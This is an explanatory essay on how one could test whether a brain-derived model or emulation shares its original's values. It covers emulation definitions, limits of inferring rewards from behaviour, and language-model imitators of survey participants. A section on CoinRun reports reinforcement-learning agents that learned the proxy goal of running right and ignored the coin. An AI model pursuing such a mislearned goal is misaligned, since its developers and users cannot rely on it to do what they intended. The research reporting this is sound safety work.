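# What evidence would show that a brain-derived model shares the original's values

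## What is a brain-derived model, and what would it mean for it to share someone's values?

A brain-derived model is a computer model whose structure or parameters come from data about a real brain. The data may be a map of the brain's wiring, recordings of its activity, or both. The original is the worm, fly, mouse or person the data came from. Neuroscientists build such models to find out how circuits produce behavior and, eventually, to test treatments on a computer before giving them to patients. Some people also hope that an artificial mind modeled closely on a human brain would inherit human values and so be safer than other AI. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons describes starting out with that hope but being less confident in it now because AI has advanced so fast.

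Testing whether a brain-derived model shares the original's values requires defining both "brain-derived model" and "the same values". Such a model can reproduce much of a brain or almost none of it, and "the same values" can mean at least four different things, one of which a fairly simple program could satisfy.

### How much of the brain is in the model

A behavioral imitator is a model trained on what someone said or did, such as their letters, their purchases, or the transcript of a long interview. It uses no brain data and is the natural comparison for a brain-derived model. If an imitator can pass a test of shared values, a brain-derived model's success on the same test does not show that the brain data contributed anything.

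Models fitted to recorded activity capture a little of the brain. Researchers record the firing of neurons in a living animal, write down equations for a network, and adjust the numbers in those equations until the network's activity resembles the recordings. But they can record only a limited amount. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, put the best coverage at roughly half the neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, about 80 percent of the brain in larval zebrafish, and a million neurons in the mouse, or about 1 percent of its brain. Sessions last minutes to hours. In humans, the methods that cover the whole brain from outside the skull cannot pick out single neurons. Longer recordings would not fully solve the problem, because different circuits can produce identical activity, so many settings of a model can fit the same recordings equally well.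 To choose among them, experimenters have to stimulate one neuron and watch what happens in another.

A connectome-constrained simulation starts from anatomy instead. A connectome is a map of which neurons in a nervous system connect to which, and by how many synapses. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) describes it as a matrix in which the entry $A_{ij}$ gives the number of synapses from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, sometimes with a plus or minus sign for connections that excite or inhibit. The matrix lacks the exact strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron, so modelers take those numbers from the literature, fit them, or guess. Most also replace each real neuron with a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit, which sums its inputs, lets the total drain away over time, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. Such models now cover the whole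 brain of the fruit fly, some 140,000 neurons, but Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) says that its model largely lacks internal states, learning and hormonal changes.

The word "derived" can describe a very loose link between a model and a brain, as a case recounted by Schons shows. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors. They extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one team member's brain, which was far too coarse to show individual cells, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, five to ten times fewer than it should have. The model ran at 1/120 of real speed for about five minutes of biological time. It is literally a model of an identifiable person, built from that person's brain, but there is no reason to think it shares any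 of that person's values.

The most complete kind of brain-derived model is a whole-brain emulation, which models an entire brain and reproduces its internal workings as well as its output. Nobody has built one for any animal. Schons argues that a viable emulation would need the wiring diagram, some non-neuronal cells and modulatory systems such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with use. Schons finds no existing model that has all of these. In September 2026, after the release of a new connectome of the male fly, videos of virtual flies playing computer games spread online. Mineault examined the demonstrations and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies".

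Whose values a model could share also depends on whose brain data it was built from. The first worm connectome combined data from several animals, and Schons expects the first emulations to pool data from many individuals too, which would make them generic. For some time, then, the original will usually be a species. A perfect model of a generic fly could share what flies in general want, but not the quirks of any one fly. Preserving a particular person's values would require a model of that person's brain, which even optimists expect to come later.

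### Simulation, emulation and the diary

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) borrowed a distinction from computer science that the field still uses. A simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation also mimics the internal causal dynamics that produce them, at some suitable level of description. In the stricter version of this distinction, a system has an internal state $x$ that changes by a rule $f$, so that $x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))$ for an input $I$, and it produces an output $O(t) = g(x(t))$. A second system has state $X$, rule $F$ and read-out $G$. It simulates the first if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the first if, in addition, $F = f$ once the states have been matched one to one. This extra condition rules out cases where the outputs match only because $G$ was chosen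 to produce the right behavior from the wrong internal process.

Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the distinction and add that an emulation behaves like the original "for the same underlying reasons". Their example of a simulation is a large language model trained on one person's diary. It learns the statistical patterns of the text and can reproduce the author's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up something plausible, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory itself or report that there was none. They attribute this difference to the diary containing far less information than anyone would need to work out the state of the writer's brain.

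That argument is strong for memories and weaker, I think it is fair to say, for values.

A diary could carry a fair amount of information about its author's values, because something the author cared about for thirty years will turn up on page after page, even though a summer they never wrote about will be missing. But the diary contains only what the author chose to write down. The prediction that the diary model will fail in new situations is based on reasoning, and no experiment has tested it in this case.

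*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) introduces the term "minimal brain emulation" to mark where simulation ends and emulation begins. According to the report's accompanying website, the model must cover approximately all the neurons, follow an accurate synapse-level connectome, include a diversity of cell types, use at least "point neurons" (units that treat a whole cell as a single electrical point), and run at the timescale on which neurons fire. A model that meets these requirements is a candidate, but its fidelity has to be measured separately.

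That list omits plasticity, the capacity of connections to change with experience, and neuromodulators, the chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole circuits respond. Schons, writing alone, counts both as necessary. This may be only a disagreement about definitions for most engineering purposes, but it is a serious gap for values, because a model could meet the published minimum and contain nothing that rises and falls with hunger.

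Both do appear in a broader set of scales, which run from no representation to a complete one. Some describe the model's internals, including the accuracy of its connections, its plasticity and its neuromodulation. Others describe what an observer could see: how complex the behavior is, whether it holds up outside the situations used to build the model, whether the model can learn over seconds, days or years, and how much personality it has. The personality scale runs from no traits, through basic and then scattered traits, to a complete profile that emerges from the neural dynamics. However, Zanichelli and colleagues state in their preface that they do not address personality preservation, and they do not explain how to establish that a model has reached the top of this scale. Even a complete personality profile would not settle whether the model shares the original's values, because two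 equally conscientious and equally warm people can devote their lives to opposite causes.

An emulation has to match the original, so good performance can count against it. Linssen and Koene (2025), who work at a foundation that promotes emulation, point out in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* that if the original has dyslexia, the emulation should have it too. Likewise, if the original has a short temper, the emulation should have one.

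### Four meanings of "the same values"

Ines, a hypothetical hospital porter, gives a tenth of her wages to the food bank on her street. Researchers ask her to make two hundred choices about money, favors and promises, then ask a copy derived from her brain to make the same choices.

In the weakest sense of "same values", the copy makes the same choices Ines made in the situations tested. An imitator trained on her bank statements and text messages might also do this.

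Then her brother loses his job, a situation unlike any in the two hundred questions. Ines stops her donation and pays his rent, but the copy keeps sending a tenth to the food bank. Her earlier answers had fitted two descriptions equally well, "give a tenth to the hungry" and "look after whoever is close by and in trouble", and the copy had the wrong one. A copy that shared her values in a fuller sense would also make the same choices as her in untested situations. This is close to the ordinary meaning of "values", which is what an agent cares about, as shown by how its choices would change across situations, including ones nobody has observed. The comparison is fair only if both have the same information. If nobody had told the copy about the brother, its donation would show only that its beliefs differed from hers.

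A better copy might also pay the rent and match Ines's choices in every new situation the researchers devise. Ines pays because the thought of her brother's eviction keeps her awake. Her distress grows until she acts and fades once the money has gone. The copy has nothing corresponding to this distress. It works out what Ines would most probably do, and does that. The two make the same choices but don't share the same motivation, meaning the internal process that makes someone want an outcome now and drives them to act on it. If Ines takes a sedative that dulls her worry, she may put off paying the rent for a week, but the copy has no worry that could be dulled in the same way.

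Emulation is supposed to provide this third kind of sameness, but the definition doesn't guarantee it, because the "underlying reasons" it refers to are causes at a chosen level of detail. If the modelers choose a level that leaves out the chemistry involved in worry, the emulation can be accurate at that level and still lack the motive.

Some months later Ines's sister tells her that she gives in order to be thanked. Ines is angry, thinks about it for a week, decides that her sister is right, and starts giving anonymously. A copy might begin with all of her motives, hear the same remark, and shrug it off. It would have shared what she wanted but not the values she holds on reflection, meaning the ones she would stand by after thinking them over. Copying her motives can also conflict with copying those values, because a complete copy would include the craving for thanks that she now wants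 to be rid of. People who want a trustworthy artificial mind presumably want the values Ines holds on reflection, but a scan of her brain would also capture motives she hasn't examined.

*Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026) helps explain why reflection is harder to copy. Brunet divides a person's observable identity into six parts. Values belong to "dispositions", a state that a copyist can duplicate. The way experience changes a person belongs to "update dynamics", which is a process and therefore harder to copy. How Ines handles her sister's remark is part of that process. Brunet admits that the division is rough, since goals and emotions don't fit neatly into any one part.

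Brunet also distinguishes fidelity to a particular person from general human-likeness. A chatbot can pass for human in conversation without resembling anyone in particular, so passing an ordinary Turing test is not evidence that a model shares someone's values in any of the four senses. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a more demanding version, a personalized Turing test, in which people who know the original try to tell the copy's responses from the original's. Ines's sister would be a good judge, but she could judge only the conversations that took place and would have to infer anything beyond them.

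People who ask whether a copy shares Ines's values often also ask whether it would be conscious and whether Ines would survive as the copy. Sandberg and Bostrom list both as possible criteria of success but choose not to examine them. Koene (2025), in *From Structure to Self*, argues that these questions become unavoidable when the purpose is to replace a person's own brain, since success then requires preserving a subjective sense of self. We can study the question about values without settling either one. Two people can share values without being the same person, and a copy could in principle want what Ines wants, in the sense of having the process that drives her choices, whether or not it is conscious.

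### How much agreement is it reasonable to demand?

If Ines answered the two hundred questions twice, some of her answers would change, because some questions are close calls for her and she is less generous on a bad day. Psychologists measure how closely a person's answers agree with their own later answers, which they call test-retest reliability. Neural recordings vary too, because a neuron responds a little differently each time the same picture is shown. Neuroscientists therefore use a noise ceiling, which is the best score a perfect model could get given the variation between repeated recordings. Both measures reflect the idea that a copy shouldn't be expected to agree with the original more closely than the original agrees with itself.

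For example, suppose every question has two possible answers, and Ines gives her usual answer nine times in ten, independently on each occasion. Her answers on two occasions then agree with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. A copy that agrees with her first set of answers 78 percent of the time has reached about 95 percent of her own consistency, since $0.78 / 0.82 \approx 0.95$, even though 78 percent looks mediocre on its own.

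A copy that always gave her usual answer would agree with her 90 percent of the time, more than she agrees with herself, because it never wavers. In that respect it would be less like her than a copy that scored 82 percent. A model can likewise match a brain recording better than a second recording does. If two recordings of the same response correlate at 0.64, and the noise in each is independent, a model that captured the underlying response perfectly would correlate with either one at $\sqrt{0.64} = 0.8$, because the model adds no noise of its own. Anyone reading that a model reached "the ceiling" therefore needs to know whether that means the correlation between two recordings or the higher correlation a perfect model would reach.

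Brunet proposes that a copy of a person should match the range of answers the person might have given, each with its proper probability, rather than the exact answers. The best copy would be one that "diverges from the original as the original would have diverged from itself". Sandberg and Bostrom had an early version of this idea. Even a system of three neurons can be chaotic, meaning that tiny initial differences grow into large ones. A flawless emulation of a brain would therefore soon drift away from its original. They count the emulation as a success if its behavior stays within the range expected of the original under the same noise.

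The ceiling depends on the questions and on the time between the two sittings. After two weeks, most of the disagreement between Ines and her earlier self is probably noise. After ten years, some of it is there because Ines has changed her mind, and a copy of the younger woman should not get credit for missing that change. Linssen and Koene ask that every test in a battery be checked for reliability before anyone relies on it, for instance by splitting it into halves and comparing the results. This matters because an unreliable test lowers the ceiling and makes it easier to reach. If a question is so vague that Ines answers it at random, coin tosses would match her answers as often as her own earlier answers do.

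## Why can the same choices come from different values?

Ines's copy kept donating when she stopped, because her earlier answers had fitted two different rules. More questions might have prevented that mistake, but economists and computer scientists have proved that some differences in what an agent wants can't be detected from its behavior, however long anyone watches. Many tests of a brain-derived model compare its behavior with the original's, so these proofs limit what such tests can show.

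### Working backward from behavior to rewards

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a programmer specifies a reward and an agent learns by trial and error how to collect as much of it as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the reward from the agent's behavior. Ng and Russell (2000) set out the modern form of the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They wanted machines to learn skills from demonstrations, and to find out what reward a natural system, such as an animal, is pursuing.

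The agent is in some state $s$, such as a place in a maze, and picks an action $a$. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state. A reward function $R$ assigns a number to each state or move. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so a reward one step away is multiplied by $\gamma$ and a reward two steps away by $\gamma^2$. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and it is optimal if no other policy brings a larger discounted total. The observer knows everything except $R$.

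Ng and Russell worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. If the reward depends only on the state, they are the ones that satisfy, for every action $a$,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0.$$

Here $P_\pi$ is the table of transition probabilities when the agent follows its policy, and $P_a$ is the same table when it takes action $a$ in every state. The inequality requires that, in each state, the observed action brings at least as much long-run reward as switching to $a$ once would.

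Observed behavior is usually optimal under many reward functions, and it is always optimal under a reward of zero everywhere. An agent that cares about nothing has no reason to prefer one action to another, so any behavior fits. Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward under which the observed behavior beats the alternatives by the widest margin. That rule produces a single answer, but the agent's real goals may not be the ones that maximize that margin.

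Someone who only wanted to imitate the agent could stop there, since every reward that passes the test fits the behavior already seen. But predicting what the agent will do in a new environment requires knowing the specific rewards it responds to, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. They studied an agent that picks better actions more often than worse ones, with a known amount of randomness. If there are three states and two actions, the agent's reward function contains six numbers, but even perfect knowledge of its choice probabilities supplies only three independent ones. In general, one number per state stays free. These free numbers are the agent's value function, the total discounted reward it can expect from each state onward. Cao and colleagues proved that an observer can choose any value function and find a reward function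 that fits the behavior exactly.

### The hungry mouse and the homesick mouse

In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell had already described a family of changes to a reward that never alter the best behavior. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and replace $R$ with

$$R' = R + \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $s$ is the state the agent leaves and $s'$ the state it enters. Programmers use this trick, called reward shaping, to give a learning agent hints along the way without changing what it should end up doing.

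Suppose a hungry mouse's world has three states: a nest, a tunnel and a pantry. From the nest, the mouse can stay put or enter the tunnel. From the tunnel, it can turn back or go on to the pantry, and the only way out of the pantry leads to the nest. The mouse gets a reward of 8 for reaching the pantry and 0 for any other move. Let $\gamma = 0.5$, and let $\Phi$ be 0 for the nest and the tunnel and −16 for the pantry.

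| Move | $R$ (hungry mouse) | $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ | $R'$ (homesick mouse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nest to nest | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nest to tunnel | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tunnel to nest | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tunnel to pantry | 8 | −8 | 0 |
| Pantry to nest | 0 | +16 | 16 |

The homesick mouse gets no reward from the food, only from arriving home after being in the pantry. Yet both mice run the same endless loop from nest to tunnel to pantry to nest. In the tunnel, the hungry mouse is one move away from a reward of 8. The homesick mouse is two moves away from a reward of 16, and the discount for the extra move halves that to 8.

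The trick works for any $\Phi$ because the added terms cancel. The formula subtracts what it added for entering a state one step later, when the agent leaves. Over a long run, only $-\Phi$ of the starting state remains, which is the same for every plan and so doesn't change which plan is best.

Recent work has defined this limit more precisely but has not removed it. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) includes a proof that behavior in one environment determines a reward only up to shaping, however rich the data. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that behavior doesn't determine rewards for situations the agent never reaches. For Ines, those situations could include a war or a famine.

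### Opposite goals with opposite planning

Unlike the mice, which plan well, real people procrastinate and misjudge odds, so an observer has to work out how someone plans as well as what they want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how much harder this makes the problem. It splits a person into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns wants into actions and includes the person's biases. From behavior, an observer can learn only the policy $p(R)$ that the two produce together.

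Perhaps Ines wants the people on her street to eat and is fairly good at bringing that about. Or perhaps she wants them to starve and plans so badly that she always picks the action that serves this aim worst. If a planner $p$ turns a reward $R$ into behavior $p(R)$, the reversed planner $-p$ does with any reward what $p$ would do with its negative, so $(-p)(-R) = p(R)$. Maximizing $R$ and minimizing $-R$ are the same behavior. More observation can't separate the two explanations, because both fit everything Ines would do in any situation.

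Simplicity doesn't rule out the starving story, though most people would reject it as needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of something. Adding two minus signs to the program for the true pair gives the reversed pair, so the two are about equally simple. Some absurd explanations are among the simplest available. One pairs a reward of zero with a planner that ignores rewards and outputs whatever Ines does. Another rewards her for doing exactly what she does and pairs that with a planner that takes the nearest reward.

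A sensible account of Ines is probably longer than either, because it must also record which of her choices were mistakes and how large they were. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this as a conjecture. They cite an experiment in which irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planning would have to include the sizes of such effects. Their simplicity results also assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short. Even without the conjecture, simplicity doesn't favor a goal over its opposite.

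When a woman donates to a food bank, people don't suspect her of trying to starve anyone. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and how badly they plan, and that these assumptions don't come from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and argue that any machine inferring human values will need some too.

### How far can more evidence narrow the answer?

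The mice are easier to tell apart than the two versions of Ines, and several results show how. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the observer change the environment. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square $x$. Perhaps only $x$ is rewarding, or perhaps a second square $y$ on some of those paths gives a smaller reward. The observer can distinguish these cases by moving the walls. If the agent goes to $y$ when $y$ is within 4 steps and $x$ is at least 11 steps away, then $y$ is rewarding, and the observer can estimate the size of its reward from the distances.

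Amin and Singh then imagined an experimenter who could change the transition rule at will. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by having the agent choose between pairs. Then, for every other state, the agent chooses between staying there for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is almost indifferent, which places each state on a scale from 0 to 1. The number of environments required grows only with $\log(d/\epsilon)$, for $d$ states and a precision of $\epsilon$. They also simulated a more limited experimenter who could only build walls in a 10-by-10 grid, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, even the best estimate was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square. After 25 mazes chosen for how much they would reveal, the largest error averaged 0.27.

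Changing how much the agent discounts the future can also work. Cao and colleagues proved that behavior under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, usually determines the reward up to a constant. Suppose each mouse can get a crumb worth 6 at the nest if it turns back from the tunnel. At $\gamma = 0.5$, both mice still go on to the pantry. At $\gamma = 0.25$, which makes them more impatient, the hungry mouse still goes on for its 8, but the homesick mouse turns back for the crumb because its 16, which is an extra step away, is now worth only 4.

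Changing the environment doesn't always reveal which values a mouse has. Suppose we remove the crumb, restore the old discount factor, and fit the pantry with a door that locks behind any mouse that enters. The hungry mouse goes in for the food. Whether the homesick mouse does too depends on its reward for being locked in, which the table doesn't list because neither mouse had ever stayed in the pantry. If that reward is zero, the homesick mouse stays out, since it couldn't get home again. But the shaping formula gives a reward of $0.5 \times (-16) + 16 = 8$ for every step spent there, and a mouse with that reward goes in just as the hungry mouse does. The 1999 result holds in every environment as long as the discount factor stays the same. Cao and colleagues can exclude such a mouse only because they assume that the reward for taking an action in a given state stays fixed when the action's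 consequences change.

If two mice would make the same choices in every possible environment, they share values in that behavioral sense and differ only in motivation. Someone who just wants to predict what the animal will do next may not care about that difference. They may not even need to know the exact reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that a reward inferred from behavior in environments with sufficiently different transition rules can transfer to new environments, even if it hasn't been fully identified.

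The other way to narrow the answer is to assume something about the planner, most often that people choose better options more often than worse ones. That rules out the Ines who wants her neighbors to starve. But a wrong assumption can do more damage than making no assumption. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that assuming perfect planning can lead to the wrong reward if the person's planning is even slightly imperfect, and that every standard assumption can do so if the observer has the wrong discount factor or the wrong model of how actions lead to outcomes. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024), an observer who uses the wrong discount factors can end up with a set of candidate rewards that doesn't include the true one. This is a practical problem when inferring human values, because nobody knows people's discount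 factors in advance and people hold false beliefs about what their actions will do.

What remains undetermined therefore depends on what the observer can vary and is willing to assume.

| What the observer has | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| Complete behavior in one environment, with known planning and discounting (Cao and colleagues) | One free number per state |
| Optimal behavior in any environment the observer likes, with rewards that depend only on the state (Amin and Singh) | The unit and zero point of the reward scale, and whether the agent cares about anything at all |
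| Behavior under two discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments, with known planning and a fixed reward for each action in each state (Cao and colleagues) | A constant added to every reward |
| Optimal behavior in any number of environments at one discount factor, with rewards that may depend on where a move leads (Ng, Harada and Russell) | At least every change that shaping allows |
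| Complete behavior, with nothing known about planning (Armstrong and Mindermann) | Everything, including whether the agent wants $R$ or its opposite |

An unknown constant or unit is harmless, since adding 5 to every reward changes nothing anyone cares about. The other gaps could all matter to someone who wants to know why a copy behaves the way it does.

### The agents that ran past the coin

In one experiment, agents learned a goal that their training had failed to distinguish from the intended one. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels of CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right. When the experimenters then put it in random places,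 the agents still dodged the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They had learned to go right, which had earned exactly the same reward in training as getting the coin.

A success rate can hide differences in values. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and found that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 test levels. A crude program that only moved right, sometimes jumping, got it 55.50 percent of the time because the coin was often in the way, so the agent's rate is weak evidence of even a moderate interest in coins. The small difference could easily come from the trained agent being better at staying alive. Using their own proprietary method, the researchers generated two candidate goals, had a person pick the right one, and trained further on that choice, which raised the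 rate to 71.70 percent.

Slightly more varied training fixed the problem in this game. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when just 2 percent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, got agents that found coins anywhere after training them with coins scattered over only the rightmost fifth of each level. Such fixes depend on knowing which two goals to separate, and on the cases that separate them not being too rare. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that ordinary training can settle on the wrong goal if those cases are rare enough, and proposes training against the worst case instead of the average. A researcher testing a copy of Ines doesn't have a list of the goals the copy might have instead of hers.

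Langosco and colleagues also found that the agent's "actor", which chose its moves, had learned a different goal from its "critic", which estimated how much reward lay ahead. In 950 game images, the critic's estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to them. The critic's estimate peaked when the agent was touching the end wall, so the experimenters made that wall passable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going right, past the spot where the critic's estimate was highest.

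### Inferring the brain's reward functions

Researchers can look inside an animal's brain, which they can't do with a policy. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a review of ways neuroscience might make AI safer, includes a proposal to infer the brain's loss and reward functions. A loss function is a quantity that a learning system adjusts itself to reduce. The proposal combines inverse reinforcement learning, comparisons across species and task-driven networks. Researchers train these artificial networks on a candidate goal to see whether their internal activity comes to resemble the brain's. Mineault and colleagues describe many of the review's ideas as embryonic.

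In principle, brain data could supply what behavior leaves out. Cao and colleagues proved that the policy and the value function together determine the reward. The two mice behave identically, but over endless laps, being in the pantry is worth about 2.29 to the hungry mouse and 18.29 to the homesick one. Being in the tunnel is worth about 9.14 to both. The reward for a move the mouse makes is the value of the state it leaves minus $\gamma$ times the value of the state it enters. The reward for stepping from the tunnel into the pantry is therefore $9.14 - 0.5 \times 2.29 \approx 8$ for the hungry mouse and $9.14 - 0.5 \times 18.29 \approx 0$ for the homesick one. A recording of each mouse's expected reward would distinguish the mice without any change to their world.

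The main difficulty is knowing that a recording measures the animal's expected reward. Researchers would need to find the right neurons, work out the units, and establish the sign, since activity that rises with punishment could look just like activity that rises with reward. Otherwise they would face Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again, with firing rates in place of behavior. Unlike someone who only watches, they can change the signal and see whether the animal approaches or avoids things. But even a signal known to estimate reward may not predict behavior. CoinRun's critic was built to estimate reward, and the experimenters could read its output exactly, but that output still wrongly predicted where the agent would go.

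### Does copying the brain avoid the problem?

Someone building an emulation of Ines doesn't need to infer her goals. If her values come from a process in her brain, a machine that runs the same process has the same values, even if nobody has written them down. The builder doesn't have to decide whether Ines plans well for good ends or terribly for bad ones, because the copy gets both her planner and her rewards, whichever description is true. Similarly, a copy of the CoinRun agent would include both the actor and the critic, and would run through the wall just as the original did.

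That argument is valid, and it is the best reason to expect more from a brain-derived model than from a behavioral imitator. But it is hard to establish that the process is the same. Suppose the two mice have identical connectomes and differ only in how strongly some synapses respond to the taste of food and others to the smell of the nest, which a connectome doesn't record. A modeler who adjusts those strengths until the model runs the recorded laps could end up with a model of either mouse. The modeler would now be uncertain about the parameters instead of the rewards, and a behavioral test of the finished model would have the same limits as before.

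Still, someone building a model from a brain has more to go on than someone who only observes behavior. Nobody can observe a reward function directly, but researchers can measure a synapse or stimulate a neuron. Each measurement excludes some models that would have passed every behavioral test. How many measurements would be enough depends on which details of the brain affect values. Mineault and colleagues warn that a replica may behave in unintended ways if its physical details are wrong or its inputs differ from the original's.

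They would also rather copy particular beneficial properties of the brain than a whole mind with its weaknesses. But anyone who wants to keep Ines's kindness without her craving for thanks again has to infer which parts of the process produce each trait.

A good copy would make it easier to infer values from choices, though. Amin and Singh's all-powerful experimenter is unrealistic for a living person, because nobody can rebuild a person's world at will and the person remembers each attempt. An experimenter could test a copy in thousands of environments, restarting it from the same state each time. The results would show the copy's values in far more detail than anyone could learn Ines's by studying her directly. They would apply to Ines only if other evidence had already established that the copy works by the same process as her brain.

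## How closely can a model copy a person's behavior without using the brain?

Behavioral imitators use no brain data, so the best of them set a baseline that a brain-derived model has to beat. The best today are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Researchers either give such a model a detailed account of one person or train it further on the recorded choices of many people.

### What a two-hour interview can predict

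In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built imitators of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked with each participant for two hours, following a script that sociologists had written for a different project. It asked for the person's life story, then about topics such as race and policing, and added its own follow-up questions. To make each "agent", the researchers put the whole transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person. The participants and their agents then answered the same questions, and the participants answered them again two weeks later.

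The main test used 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of people's attitudes and circumstances. The agents gave the participant's own answer 68.85 percent of the time, or on about 122 questions. The participants repeated their own answers 81.25 percent of the time, or on about 144. Dividing the first figure by the second gives

$$\frac{68.85}{81.25} \approx 0.85.$$

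This is the source of the often-quoted figure of 85 percent, which is not the share of answers the agents got right. On the same scale, random guessing would have scored 0.33, and agents given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71. The interview therefore raised the score by 0.14, to 0.85. A copy whose answers never varied could score above 1.

In late 2026 Park and colleagues revised the paper and retitled it *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They dropped 27 survey questions that resembled interview questions and replaced the original language model, GPT-4o, with the much newer Claude Opus 5.5. They also tried giving the model each participant's answers to other survey questions along with the interview.

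| Source of the answers | Agreement with the participant | Divided by the participant's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| The commonest answer to each question | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| Agent with the interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Agent with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| The participant, two weeks later | 79.5% | 1 |

Always picking the most popular answer, without knowing anything about the participant, would score 0.75. Agents given the interview closed half the gap between that score and the participants' own consistency, and agents given both the interview and the survey answers closed two-thirds of it. Having more of the transcript made little difference. When the researchers deleted a random 80 percent of each one, agreement fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent.

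Many of the correct answers reveal little about anyone's values. The interviews stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, when one participant mentioned being a student, the model inferred that this person probably had no supervisor at work. Interviews helped most with questions about background, work, religion and well-being, while survey answers predicted attitudes better.

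Five economic games came closer to testing values, because participants played for real money and had to weigh their own earnings against other people's. In the dictator game, one player decides how much of a sum to share with another. The agents predicted participants' choices no better than guessing the average choice in each game. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.28 for that guess and 0.27 to 0.29 for the various agents. The participants' own choices differed by only 0.21 between the two sessions, so there was something stable about each person that the interviews hadn't captured. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may record the values people express without showing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. A model built from an interview with Ines could reproduce her description of herself as generous but fail to predict how much she would give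 a stranger.

### Why digital twins did so much worse

Other researchers call an imitator of one person a digital twin. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) presents a public dataset for building them, drawn from 2,058 Americans who each answered 500 questions about their personality, finances, reasoning and opinions, which took 2.42 hours on average. Twins built from these answers at first looked about as good as Park's agents, scoring 88 percent when their score was divided by the participants' own consistency.

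For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues then invited the same people back for 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or to apply for a job. For each outcome, the researchers measured how closely the differences between people matched the differences between their twins. The average correlation was 0.20. They also scored accuracy by how close each twin's answer was to the person's, relative to the available range, so an exact match would score 1. Twins with all 500 answers scored 0.748, twins with 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, and a model with no personal information scored 0.734. Random answers scored 0.629.

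Much of the difference between the two correlations comes from how the researchers calculated them. Park and colleagues correlated each person's answers with the agent's across many questions, while Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation across people for each question. Suppose Ines and a neighbor rate three statements from 1 to 7: that theft is wrong, that jumping a queue is fine, and that most people can be trusted. Ines answers 7, 1 and 5, and her neighbor answers 6, 2 and 3. A model that answers 6.5, 1.5 and 4 for everyone correlates at 0.98 with Ines and 0.96 with her neighbor, because both of them condemn theft and queue-jumping. But its answers don't show which of them is more trusting, and Peng and colleagues' method would give it a correlation of zero.

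Park's personality results show the same effect. Predictions by agents given only demographic facts had a correlation of 0.73 with actual scores across each person's five main traits, but their errors were as large as if the agents had predicted the sample's average personality for everyone.

The questions were different too. The General Social Survey covers topics that tend to come up when people describe their lives, while Peng and colleagues included new topics and newly designed experiments. The twins showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stay with whatever option is already selected, in a classic experiment but not in a new one. The language model's training data probably included descriptions of the classic experiment, so its success there is poor evidence that it was imitating those people accurately.

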